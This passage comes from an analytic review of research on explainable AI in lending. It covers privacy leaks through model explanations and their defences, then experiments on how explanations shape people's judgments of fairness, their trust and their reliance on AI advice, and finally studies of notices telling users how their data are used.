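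*DeepLeak* reports only a small loss of usefulness, but it measures usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that was identical for every input would get a perfect result. The researchers also considered a measure of fidelity but rejected it because its values varied too widely between methods. The defence has no mathematical guarantee, and the researchers chose its settings by testing them against their own attack, so a different attack might do better.

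A defence can also fail because it leaves explanations unprotected. MemGuard alters a model's confidence scores to confuse anyone attempting membership inference, but doesn't change the explanations. Oksuz and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues' attack, which uses explanations, still reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 against MemGuard, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Part of that success came from how the attack queried the model. Even so, a bank that tested MemGuard only against attacks on its predictions would have overestimated how well its customers were protected.

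Ezzeddine and colleagues combine private training with a procedure that uses fewer records. It starts with a tenth of the training data and repeatedly adds the 50 records with the least certain predictions. After 50 rounds it has used about half of the brain-activity records available for training, and the final model cannot leak the membership of people whose records it never used. But the procedure selects difficult cases, and earlier studies found that difficult records tend to leak most. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the private training in this defence reduced leakage but also reduced accuracy.

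The table draws on Oksuz and colleagues' comparison of what each defence covers.

| Defence | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Private training | Training records such as Beth's | Ana's application, the bank's model |
| Patel and colleagues' private explanations | The reference records used to calculate the explanation | Ana's application, the bank's model |
| Clipping, masking and noise | Membership of the training data, against the attacks tested | Possibly Ana's application and the model, since *DeepLeak* did not test these |
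| MemGuard | Membership, against attacks that use only predictions | Anything the explanations reveal |
| Counterfactuals generated with differential privacy | The bank's model, against copying | Other kinds of explanation, including those an attacker works out from predictions |
| Limits on who can see stored explanations and for how long | Ana's application | Explanations that Ana shares herself |

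Noise can also protect an applicant's details. Oksuz and colleagues cite work by Allana and Dara that added noise to attributions and measured attacks on personal attributes, explanation fidelity and model accuracy together. Measuring these together matters because a small amount of noise may give no protection. In one test against model copying, changing the explanations reduced the copy's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

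### Experiments on all three goals

Very few experiments vary privacy, fairness and explanations at the same time. *FAIRPLAI* comes close, because Sanchez and colleagues trained models with different values of ε and different fairness constraints, and wanted people to choose between them. Applying both privacy and fairness constraints reduced accuracy on all five data sets, from 80 to 51 per cent on Adult and from 76 to 69 per cent on COMPAS. The result for Adult is very poor, since a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about three-quarters of the time.

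Sanchez and colleagues also report that, at ε = 1, the models chosen through *FAIRPLAI* met their targets for both fairness and accuracy on three of the five data sets. They give an accuracy of 82 per cent for the Adult data set in that test, but their chart of accuracy at different values of ε shows 54 to 68 per cent for the same data. They do not explain the difference, so the evidence that the system can meet all its targets is weak.

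The study measured privacy only by ε and did not test the models with privacy attacks. Its "explanations" do not cover the models' decisions. They are plain-language versions of the chosen settings, such as a statement that approval rates will differ by no more than five percentage points. Participants matched these statements to the right settings 91 per cent of the time, which suggests that people can understand what a bank has promised, but the statements would not tell a refused applicant why the bank turned her down.

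The other experiments each leave out at least one goal:

| Study | Privacy | Group fairness | Explanations of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Varied ε | Not measured | Measured error |
| *DeepLeak* | Measured leakage | Not measured | Measured stability |
| Ezzeddine and colleagues | Varied ε and measured leakage | Not measured | Measured quality of counterfactuals |
| Suleymanov and colleagues | Varied ε and measured leakage | Varied and measured | None |
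| Sanchez and colleagues | Varied ε | Varied and measured | None |

In a full experiment, researchers would train models with several levels of privacy and several fairness constraints, then measure for each group the fidelity of the explanations and the leakage they add. This would take a lot of data. To find out how many training records an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging only one person in 1,000, researchers need at least 1,000 people outside the training data in every subgroup. German Credit, a standard data set in this field that Suleymanov and colleagues used, has only 1,000 people in total.

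## Experiments on how explanations change fairness judgments

An explanation can help correct an unfair model only if somebody reads it and recognises the problem. Researchers test this by showing people decisions with different explanations and asking how fair the decisions seem. In some experiments the participants also make the final decisions, so the researchers can check whether the explanations make those decisions fairer.

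### Four explanations of one decision

Binns and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation: past cases, lists of influential inputs, demographic statistics and counterfactuals. They first interviewed 19 people about invented decisions, such as refused loans and frozen bank accounts. In an online experiment, another 325 people then read 12 cases each, with either the same kind of explanation throughout or none. The kind of explanation made little difference to how just the decisions seemed, except in ratings of whether the factors were appropriate and, for loans only, whether the process was fair.

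The kind of explanation mattered more in a second online experiment, in which 65 people read about applicants who were each turned down by four lenders or insurers. Each company gave a different kind of explanation. Participants rated explanations based on past cases consistently lower than counterfactuals, both for the fairness of the process and for the factors considered. Ana could make this comparison only if she applied to several banks. If she has just one letter, the experiment with 325 people is closer to her situation.

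Binns and colleagues' explanations did not come from a real model, so participants had no actual bias to detect. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) used the same four kinds of explanation, but took them from a working model that predicted reoffending from the COMPAS records. Changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the model's prediction in 23 test cases, but not in 992 others. The researchers also trained a second version on altered data, which reduced the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036.

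The researchers recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw predictions about six defendants, all with the same kind of explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the software had made each prediction fairly. Participants gave lower ratings to the version of the software that relied more on race, and to predictions that depended on the defendant's race. They distinguished more sharply between those predictions and the rest when they saw explanations of the individual case (counterfactuals or past cases) than when they saw explanations of the whole model. The difference was clearest between counterfactuals and lists of weights. A counterfactual could state that the software would have made the opposite prediction for a white defendant.

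Only participants who objected to the use of race rated the more biased version as less fair. About a third of participants considered its use fair or were neutral, and their ratings did not drop. The evidence that counterfactuals were best at exposing the bias is weaker than it looks, because the result became statistically significant only after Dodge and colleagues added participants' prior opinions to the analysis.

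The experiment also made the problem easier to find than it would be in practice. Race decided the prediction for two of the six defendants each person saw. Someone who read 50 explanations chosen at random from the test data would expect to find about one such case.

Explanations based on past cases again tended to get the lowest ratings. In Dodge and colleagues' study, these explanations reported how many past defendants with identical details had the predicted outcome. One participant objected that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 others, of whom little more than half had reoffended. In 16 per cent of the test data, fewer than half of the identical defendants had the predicted outcome. The low ratings may therefore have been a sensible response to weak evidence. A bank that chose whichever explanation its customers rated fairest might hide such weaknesses.

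### More information and higher ratings

Banks can also combine several kinds of explanation. In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) showed 397 people a home loan application that a real model had refused. Each person received one of four amounts of information, then rated the system's trustworthiness and informational fairness from 1 to 5. Informational fairness meant whether the applicant had received adequate information about the decision.

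| Information given | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness | Wanted more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the lender refused the loan | 2.71 | 3.01 | 79% |
| Also the factors considered | 2.93 | 3.10 | 46% |
| Also the factors' order of importance | 3.30 | 3.43 | 37% |
| Also three counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 | 22% |

People who received more information were more satisfied with it, and their trust also rose, though by less. In the researchers' statistical model, the effect of information on informational fairness was 0.37 and the link from informational fairness to trust was 0.78, which multiply to give an indirect effect on trust of 0.29. The direct effect was −0.09, perhaps because the explanations also revealed things that people disliked, so the total effect was 0.20.

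When a lender listed gender among its factors, participants often assumed it was using gender with bad intent. Many felt better when they learned that gender ranked last of the 11 factors. That reassurance may be misplaced, because a lender can rank gender low and still rely on proxies for it, such as marital status, which ranked sixth.

A lender could get a high score for informational fairness by describing a discriminatory rule thoroughly. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski did not measure how fair their model was, so they could not tell whether the extra trust was deserved. They suggest repeating the experiment with a trustworthy system and an untrustworthy one. For the untrustworthy system, more information should ideally raise informational fairness and lower trust.

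In an earlier pilot, *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021) asked participants whether the decision process itself was fair. The rating was 3.28 among people who saw only the factors and 3.91 among those who also saw the ranking and counterfactuals. But the pilot had only 58 participants, and the difference was no longer significant at the usual threshold once the researchers controlled for characteristics such as gender.

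### Highlighted words and final decisions

A loan officer who thinks a model is unfair may overrule it, but this helps only if the recommendations she overrules are wrong. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested this with 600 people recruited online. Participants each read 14 short biographies and decided whether each one described a professor or a teacher, with an AI recommendation to help them. They earned a small bonus for every correct answer.

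The researchers built two models that gave identical recommendations for these biographies. One relied on words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other on words that predict gender, such as "husband", "wife" and pronouns. A third of the participants saw the first model's most important words highlighted, a third saw the second model's, and a third saw no highlights. Both models mislabelled the same six biographies in line with stereotypes, classifying three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

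| | No highlights | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Perceived fairness, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap between female and male professors in how often participants labelled them teachers | 19.3 points | Larger than with no highlights | 9.7 points |

The small differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. An AI working alone would have been right on eight of the 14 biographies (57 per cent), so participants did barely better than it, with or without an explanation.

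People overruled the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the highlighted words were gendered than when they were job-related, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary for the University of Texas. Participants who thought the AI least fair overruled 52 per cent of its recommendations, while those who thought it fairest overruled 31 per cent. But as perceived fairness fell, people overruled both correct and mistaken recommendations more often.

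An example shows how the gender gap could halve without any gain in accuracy. The AI labelled six women as teachers, three of whom were professors. If a participant sees gendered words, becomes suspicious and overrules two of the six labels at random, on average she corrects one mistake and makes a new one. Her accuracy is unchanged, but she now mislabels two female professors instead of three. In the experiment, the gap also narrowed because participants mislabelled more male professors as teachers.

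The two models made the same recommendations, so their outcomes were equally fair. The full-point difference in perceived fairness came only from the words shown. People who saw job-related words were less likely to question the label "professor" for a man, and the gender gap grew. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that people respond to visible signs of gender, although whether a model uses gender does not determine whether it is fair. A company could exploit this by designing explanations that conceal a sensitive input, a practice researchers call fairwashing.

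### Bias through a proxy

Real lenders may not use gender at all, in which case the signs that made those participants suspicious would be missing. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested this situation. Participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, helped by a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. The model used gender for some participants and the applicant's university for others. University was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. Some participants also saw a feature attribution for each prediction.

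After participants had judged ten applicants, the researchers told them all that the model failed a common test of demographic parity, which requires the less favoured group's rate of good predictions to be at least 80 per cent of the other group's. They also told some people in the proxy condition how strongly each university was associated with gender. Participants then judged ten more applicants.

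Before these disclosures, attributions helped people notice the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used university. In both cases, people who saw attributions accepted more of the model's biased predictions, so their decisions were less fair even when attributions had helped them notice the bias.

Disclosure worked better for the proxy, university. People became more aware of the unfairness when they were told both that the model was biased and how university related to gender. Partial disclosure also worked when combined with attributions. In these conditions, participants made more favourable predictions for women, and their decisions became fairer. This may be partly because they had learned that the experiment was about fairness, which Goyal and colleagues had not mentioned while participants judged the first ten applicants.

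The disclosure also informed participants of a disparity they could hardly have worked out for themselves. In each set of ten applicants, the model made favourable predictions for two of five women and three of five men. The women's rate was two-thirds of the men's, well below the 80 per cent threshold, but the difference was one person. An attribution for each applicant could not make the disparity much clearer.

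Goyal and colleagues' results for visible gender seem to conflict with those of the biography experiment, in which gendered words led people to overrule the AI more often. The difference may come from what people were shown. In the biography experiment, the highlighted words gave people almost no legitimate reason to accept the AI's answer, whereas the loan experiment showed gender beside ordinary financial details, which may have made a biased prediction look reasonable. Neither team tested this idea. Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which explanations made people's decisions less fair, and the effect lasted after the researchers removed both the AI and its explanations.

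### Exposing injustice or managing impressions

The case for giving people reasons comes partly from research on human decisions. Binns and colleagues describe the argument that a proper explanation lets people judge whether the process was fair, which helps them judge whether the outcome was deserved. Their participants' ratings of the process correlated with their ratings of the outcome (0.69) and of understanding (0.40), which fits this argument. These correlations do not prove that understanding improved anyone's judgment, since a person who likes a decision may answer every question more generously.

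When an explanation leaves out whatever makes a decision unfair, the experiments support sceptics who think that explanations mostly influence how a system appears. Explanations that pointed to job-related words concealed the stereotyped pattern of errors, and explanations that attributed a decision to a university did not reveal the university's link with gender, so people had little reason to object in either case.

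Explanations are more useful when they show unfairness directly, as Dodge and colleagues' counterfactuals did when race decided a prediction. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of experiments, similarly reports that explanations of how an algorithm distributed benefits lowered perceived fairness when they helped people see that the distribution was uneven, and raised it when they helped people see that it was equal. At Ana's bank, showing approval rates by group would therefore be more likely to prompt justified complaints than showing a list of weights.

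People also have to agree about what counts as unfair, and their opinions can depend on what else they know. Schoeffer and colleagues cite studies in which people became more willing to accept a sensitive input after learning that it made a model more accurate or equalised its error rates. An explanation that shows a model uses race or gender, but not how this affects outcomes, may therefore prompt objections that people would drop if they knew more. Self-interest also affects judgments of fairness. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021) cite experiments in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when it predicted in their favour, even if it was biased against some groups.

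Nakao and colleagues built a prototype that shows ordinary users why a model made its loan decisions and lets them change the weight on each input. They developed it through workshops with 12 people in the United States, Britain and Japan, then tested it with 388 people online. A tool like this would need to show how each change affects approval rates. Otherwise a user might remove gender and think the problem was solved, even though removing gender hardly reduced the gap in Begley and colleagues' census model.

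### Real applicants and loan officers

Most participants in these experiments judged decisions about strangers and lost nothing if a decision was unjust. Ana would lose a loan, so she might be angrier than a crowd worker, or more willing to accept a comforting explanation. Ratings of invented cases cannot show which. She also knows things a stranger does not, such as whether the bank has the right figure for her debts.

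Someone facing a real decision might be able to challenge it, but participants in Binns and colleagues' scenarios could not appeal or ask for a human review. One interviewee complained that with an automated system "there's no sense of negotiation". *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023) therefore studies explanations alongside human oversight and contestability, the chance to challenge a decision. But many participants in the pilot by Schoeffer and colleagues preferred an automated system to a human because it judged everyone by the same rules. A bank that offered appeals could count how many succeeded with each kind of explanation. Those counts would be better evidence than participants' ratings of whether explanations help people correct mistakes.

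Crowd workers are also poor substitutes for professionals. Dodge and colleagues recruited members of the public, although it is judges who would use a tool for predicting reoffending. In the biography experiment, participants earned five pence for each correct answer and saw an AI that was wrong 43 per cent of the time. A loan officer has training, may have to justify her decisions to a manager, and sees far more than ten or 14 cases. After several hundred applications, she might notice that the model rejects most graduates of women's colleges, or she might stop reading the explanations.

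## Experiments on how explanations change trust and reliance

People tend to say they trust an AI system slightly more when it comes with explanations, and they make slightly better decisions with its help. The explanations may simply make them follow the system more often, so neither result means that they have learned when to follow it and when to overrule it.

### Pooled results

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between a system's explainability and its users' trust. They call this moderate, but it is weak by the scale in their own paper. A correlation of that size means that differences in explainability account for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. Because the result is a correlation, some of the link may run the other way. A user who already likes a system may also rate it as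 easier to understand.

*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 papers that report experiments with users, but did not calculate an average effect. In one of the studies, telling people why a system gave an output made it seem more trustworthy, but other studies found no significant benefit. Showing people a model's inner workings did not help them understand it or spot its errors, perhaps because the extra detail was too complicated. Many of the experiments used written scenarios or simulated systems instead of working AI.

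Other meta-analyses measured how well people performed. They report results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (how much individual scores vary). If loan officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 percentage points.

| Evidence | Comparison | g | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI | People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | Medium to large |
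| The same experiments | People with AI against the better of person or AI alone | −0.23 | Small |
| 420 papers on generative AI | People with AI against people alone | +0.53 | Medium |
| The same papers, where they tested AI alone | People with AI against the better of person or AI alone | −0.35 | Small to medium |
| 33 studies of AI advice with explanations | People with explained advice against people alone | +0.52 | Medium |
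| The same studies | People with explained advice against people with advice only | +0.09 | Very small |

The first two rows come from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which found that explanations made no significant difference to performance and suggested that researchers focus elsewhere. The next two come from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI. It found that people gained more from AI in experiments where the AI gave explanations. But those experiments may have differed from the others in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory.

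Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, more directly compares people who received AI advice with an explanation to people who received the advice alone. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by a g of 0.09. For the loan officers above, that would be less than one percentage point. The improvement was largest, at 0.28, in the studies whose flaws in design or reporting were most likely to mislead. In the soundest studies it was 0.05, which chance could easily produce. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

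### Following advice more often

People's stated trust is only a rough guide to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they were more willing to rely on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425), accounting for only 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. The correlation also does not show whether their reliance was appropriate.

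Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations to approve or refuse loans, and 80 of them are right. Without explanations, she follows 60 of the right recommendations and 10 of the wrong ones. The bank then adds a fluent explanation to each recommendation, which makes her 10 percentage points more likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
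|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, out of 80 | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 20 | 10 | 12 |
| Correct final decisions, out of 100 | 70 | 76 |

Her accuracy rises by six points, although she now catches only eight of the model's mistakes instead of 10. If p is the share of recommendations that are right and d is the increase in how often she follows them, she gains d × p and loses d × (1 − p), so

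change in accuracy = d × (2p − 1)

The explanations therefore help her only because the model is right more than half the time. If it were right in 40 cases out of 100, the same explanations would reduce her accuracy by two points. This arithmetic may also explain the result in *AutoAnalysis*. When an AI system is better than its user, anything that makes the user follow it more often tends to improve the results.

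Appropriate reliance is a stricter test, which an explanation passes if it widens the gap between how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Before the bank added explanations, the officer followed 75 per cent of correct advice and 50 per cent of wrong advice. Afterwards, she followed 85 per cent and 60 per cent. The gap stayed at 25 points, so she was no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

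*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested how participants used advice from an AI system that drew on several kinds of data. Explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance across all decisions by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave a single recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of data. But participants overruled 40.0 per cent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped participants distinguish right advice from wrong.

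Weaker evidence suggests that fluent explanations make mistakes harder to catch. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2 per cent of an AI system's mistakes when they read its explanations, and 37.5 per cent when they saw only its estimate of how likely it was to be right. The researchers first called this a "Persuasion Paradox", but in a revised version of the paper they dropped the phrase and reported that the differences between the four kinds of help they tested fell just short of statistical significance.

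### When better understanding lowers trust

If a model is biased, a good explanation should give people a reason to trust it less. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a loan model trained on the Adult census data. On one set of test cases, the model recommended loans for 24 per cent of men and 1.4 per cent of women.

The 818 participants, most of them not experts in machine learning, each saw seven loan recommendations from a model. Each recommendation came with a chart showing how inputs such as age, education and sex had affected it. Two of the applicants were identical except for their sex, and the model recommended a loan for only one of them. Participants answered questions that tested their understanding, such as which input had mattered most. They also said whether they thought the model was biased and how much they trusted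 it.

The first part of the study compared six kinds of chart, including SHAP and LIME. People who understood the model better trusted it less, with a fairly weak correlation of −0.28. Perceived bias seems to explain the link, because comprehension had almost no link with trust once the researchers accounted for perceived bias. In their statistical model, each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust, which gives comprehension an indirect effect on trust of about −0.63.

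Those figures could not show causation, so Kaufman and colleagues ran three further experiments. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating each input's effect instead of leaving people to infer it from a graph | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
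| Explaining the biased model with a more complicated chart | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

### Whether a fall in trust is a success

The result in the first row is closer to a success than a failure by Jacovi and Miller's standard of warranted trust, although a bank that wanted its customers' trust might see it as a failure. The second row comes close to the test Jacovi and Miller proposed. Trust rose when the model became fairer, so participants were responding to at least some of what the model did.

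However, participants may have been responding to the wrong thing, depending on what they were trusting the model to do. The trust score combined questions about the model's accuracy, the soundness of its data, and whether participants would let it decide on loans for themselves and others. The biased model was slightly more accurate than the fairer one (81.4 per cent against 79.0), so someone who cared only about accuracy had no reason to trust it less.

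Participants also trusted the model more when they expected it to give them a loan, or thought it would be right to refuse them. This was associated with a difference in trust of 1.26 standard deviations, nearly three times the effect of making the model fairer. Some people considered even the fairer model discriminatory because sex and age were among its inputs. So trust can fall when it should not, and Ana's trust in her bank may depend more on whether she gets the loan than on the explanation.

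Participants in this study did not have to act on the model's advice, so we don't know whether lower trust would have led to better decisions. A loan officer who sees the bias should review the applications from women that the model refused. But if she comes to distrust the model in general, she may also overrule its correct decisions, as participants did in the experiment with professors' and teachers' biographies.

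### Reassurance without improvement

The more complicated chart raised trust in a model that was as biased as before, while hardly affecting how well people understood the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) had already shown that misleading explanations can persuade domain experts to trust a model that doesn't deserve it. Their explanations closely matched the model's outputs but hid its biases. An ordinary fidelity check might not expose such an explanation, because it would reproduce most of the model's answers.

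Explanations can also reassure people after an unfavourable decision. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, reports an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

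When people received an explanation, their confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. These changes are much larger than we would expect from the pooled results. Feeling that the court had treated them with respect accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust.

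The press release presents the results as a way for courts to strengthen trust and legitimacy. People who lose a case deserve respectful reasons, but a court can give respectful reasons for a wrong decision. Suppose 100 people lose their cases, 20 of them wrongly, and half of each group would appeal. If an explanation persuades a fifth of those 50 people to give up, regardless of the merits, the court avoids eight hopeless appeals and two people lose their chance to correct a mistake. As with the loan officer, it matters whether the explanation affects the two groups differently, and the reported figures do not separate them.

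Real litigants might react differently. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how researchers and institutions evaluate AI in the justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK affected the people whose cases went through them.

### Explanations that people can check

Defenders of explanations reply that the disappointing averages include many explanations that gave people no way to check the answer. A route drawn through a maze is easy to check. Finding the way out may take several minutes, but anyone can follow the line in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Users can learn from a list of weights what influenced the model, but not whether the model was right.

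SmarterArticles concludes from the work of Cohen, Kraus and colleagues that explanations help or harm depending on whether readers can check them. Raees and Papangelis cite a paper reporting that explanations can reduce over-reliance, and Reinhard and colleagues describe research in which counterfactual explanations reduced it for both experts and laypeople.

Giving people the evidence behind an answer may also help. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes this approach, which encourages users to think through the question for themselves, from explanations meant to help them understand the system and judge its reliability. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the evidence more reported relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. This is only an association, and people who were already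 sceptical may have been more inclined to look at the evidence.

People also need skill to check an AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI system that was right 73 per cent of the time. People working alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, and with the AI's help they reached 69 per cent, which was still worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds, people were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent accurate with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

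At Ana's bank, an attribution could help the officer check a refusal. If someone had typed Ana's debts as £80,000 instead of £8,000, her score for debt would be −150 instead of −6, and the officer could compare the figure with Ana's file. Suppose explanations of this kind enabled the officer in the earlier example to catch 16 of the model's 20 mistakes, while she still followed 60 of its 80 right recommendations. She would make 76 correct decisions, as many as with the fluent explanations, but she would catch twice as many mistakes. If the model deteriorated until only 40 of its 100 recommendations were right, and she still caught mistakes and followed right recommendations at the same rates, she would make 78 correct decisions, compared with 58 with the fluent explanations.

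This defence is hard to apply to lending, because the officer can check Ana's debts but not whether Ana would repay. If the model underrates people who have recently changed jobs, the refusal may be a mistake even when every figure in the explanation is correct. The bank could look for such errors by comparing the model's past predictions with borrowers' repayment records, but it would have no such records for the people it refused.

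## Studies of telling users how their data are used

A bank that tells customers how it uses their data may lose some of their trust if they dislike what they learn, but it may also gain trust merely by seeming open. Suppose Ana reads that her bank keeps her application for six years and shares it with a credit reference agency. She may trust the bank more because those uses seem reasonable to her, or because the bank seems honest for explaining them. In the second case, she might have been just as reassured if the bank had also told her, in the same friendly tone, that it sells her details to insurers.

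Researchers can separate these effects by giving different people different notices. Suppose people rate their trust in the bank from 1 to 7, with these average results:

| Notice | Trust |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 |
| "We take great care of your data" | 4.6 |
| Full notice describing ordinary uses | 5.0 |
| The same full notice, plus sales to insurers | 3.4 |

The vague notice gives no facts about what the bank does, so the 0.6 points it adds come from reassurance. The two full notices differ only in the conduct they describe, so the 1.6-point gap between them shows that people responded to the facts. Few studies of telling users how their data are used make both comparisons.

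### Descriptions of training data

Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, wrote descriptions of training data for ordinary users. They started from datasheets, which developers write for other developers, and arranged the information as questions and answers. These covered how the data were collected, whom the data described, recommended uses, known problems and general facts. For example, one answer gave the size of a photo dataset as 13,233 images of 5,749 people.

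Anik and Bunt first showed a draft to 17 people, all of whom wanted to know more about training data. Nine had not known that machine learning systems could be unfair. The participants gave low usefulness ratings to details about who had created, funded and maintained the data, so the final version left these out. Those details help people judge the organisations behind a data set, so the final version was better for judging a model than for judging how an organisation handles data.

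In the main study, 27 people read about four systems. The systems that recommended bail decisions and recognised facial expressions had small, unbalanced training sets with known problems. The other two, which assessed university applicants and identified speakers by voice, had fairly balanced data. The table gives participants' median ratings.

| Measure | Possible range | Balanced data | Flawed data |
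|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 6–42 | 31 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system | 4–28 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Comfort with the system | 1–7 | 5 | 4 |
| How well the explanation conveyed the data | 1–7 | 6 | 6 |

The differences in trust, fairness and comfort were statistically significant. Participants found explanations that revealed problems as informative as those that did not. In *Does Transparency About Training Data Change How Users Trust AI?*, a summary of the project, Anik argues that an explanation is working as intended when it lowers trust by revealing problems.

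That principle is sound, but the ratings are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The bail and facial expression systems always had the flawed data, so some of the difference in ratings may come from how people feel about those uses. Someone may object to a computer recommending who stays in jail even if its data are good. Anik and Bunt could have ruled this out by showing each system with flawed data to some participants and with balanced data to others.

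The interviews give more direct evidence of both effects. Twenty-two participants said their trust depended on what the explanations contained, while five said they trusted the systems more just because they were given an explanation. Everyone saw explanations, so the study cannot show how much trust their presence alone added. It also relied on what people said and did not test whether they would act differently.

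Participants sometimes lost trust for poor reasons. One had assumed that a clever algorithm processed some of the data, and became less confident after learning that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had done it. Using human workers to prepare data is common and is not in itself a fault.

Two-thirds of the participants said that information about whom the data described was the most influential. Ana could use it to check whether the bank's 200,000 past loans included many people like her. But balanced data do not guarantee equal approval rates, because the groups may still differ in income or debt. Twenty-one participants said the explanations helped them judge fairness, but six found them insufficient. Three of those six had machine learning experience and wanted to know which factors affected the decisions. Data-centric explanations therefore work better alongside explanations of the model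 than in place of them.

Some participants with machine learning experience worried that the descriptions would confuse other people, but only one participant reported difficulty, which was with the English. However, participants were asked to explore each explanation and spent an average of 31 minutes on the four explanations and their questionnaires, while Ana might spend only a few seconds on a notice from her bank.

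A longer explanation may also raise trust without giving people much more reason for it. *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) describes an experiment in which 32 people saw summary or detailed descriptions of training data. Participants rated the detailed versions higher for trust, fairness and understanding, and preferred them even though they took more mental effort. Letting people open the details on demand did not reliably reduce that effort. Both versions conveyed the same core facts, so some of the extra trust may have come from the detailed version seeming more thorough.

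Anik and Bunt tested whether people really understood more by asking them to list each system's advantages and disadvantages. The answers were hard to mark because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information. Anik and Bunt warn that the detailed versions may have made people feel they understood more than they did. Participants also read some parts and skipped others, perhaps looking for support for their first impressions.

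### What people say they want to know

Brunotte, Specht and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy Explanations*, found that 91.6 per cent of the people they surveyed were generally interested in receiving privacy explanations, which tell users why software needs their data. The researchers concluded that such explanations could be an important step towards greater trust.

Survey answers are weak evidence that people would use explanations of how their data are used. Saying yes takes little effort, and few people would want to say that they don't care what happens to their data. Interest also depends on what is at stake. All 27 participants in Anik and Bunt's first experiment wanted data-centric explanations for important decisions, but 22 considered them unnecessary for things like video recommendations. A company could get better evidence by counting how many customers open an explanation, testing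 what they remember and checking whether any change a setting or refuse to share their data.

People may also agree to terms they have not understood. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026), 293 parents evaluated a children's learning app, read its privacy policy in one of six designs and took a quiz. With three of the designs, parents who scored below 80 per cent had to review the policy and try again. With the other three, 97.3 per cent of the parents who scored below 80 per cent still consented. They may have understood the points that mattered most to them, but their consent does not show that they did.

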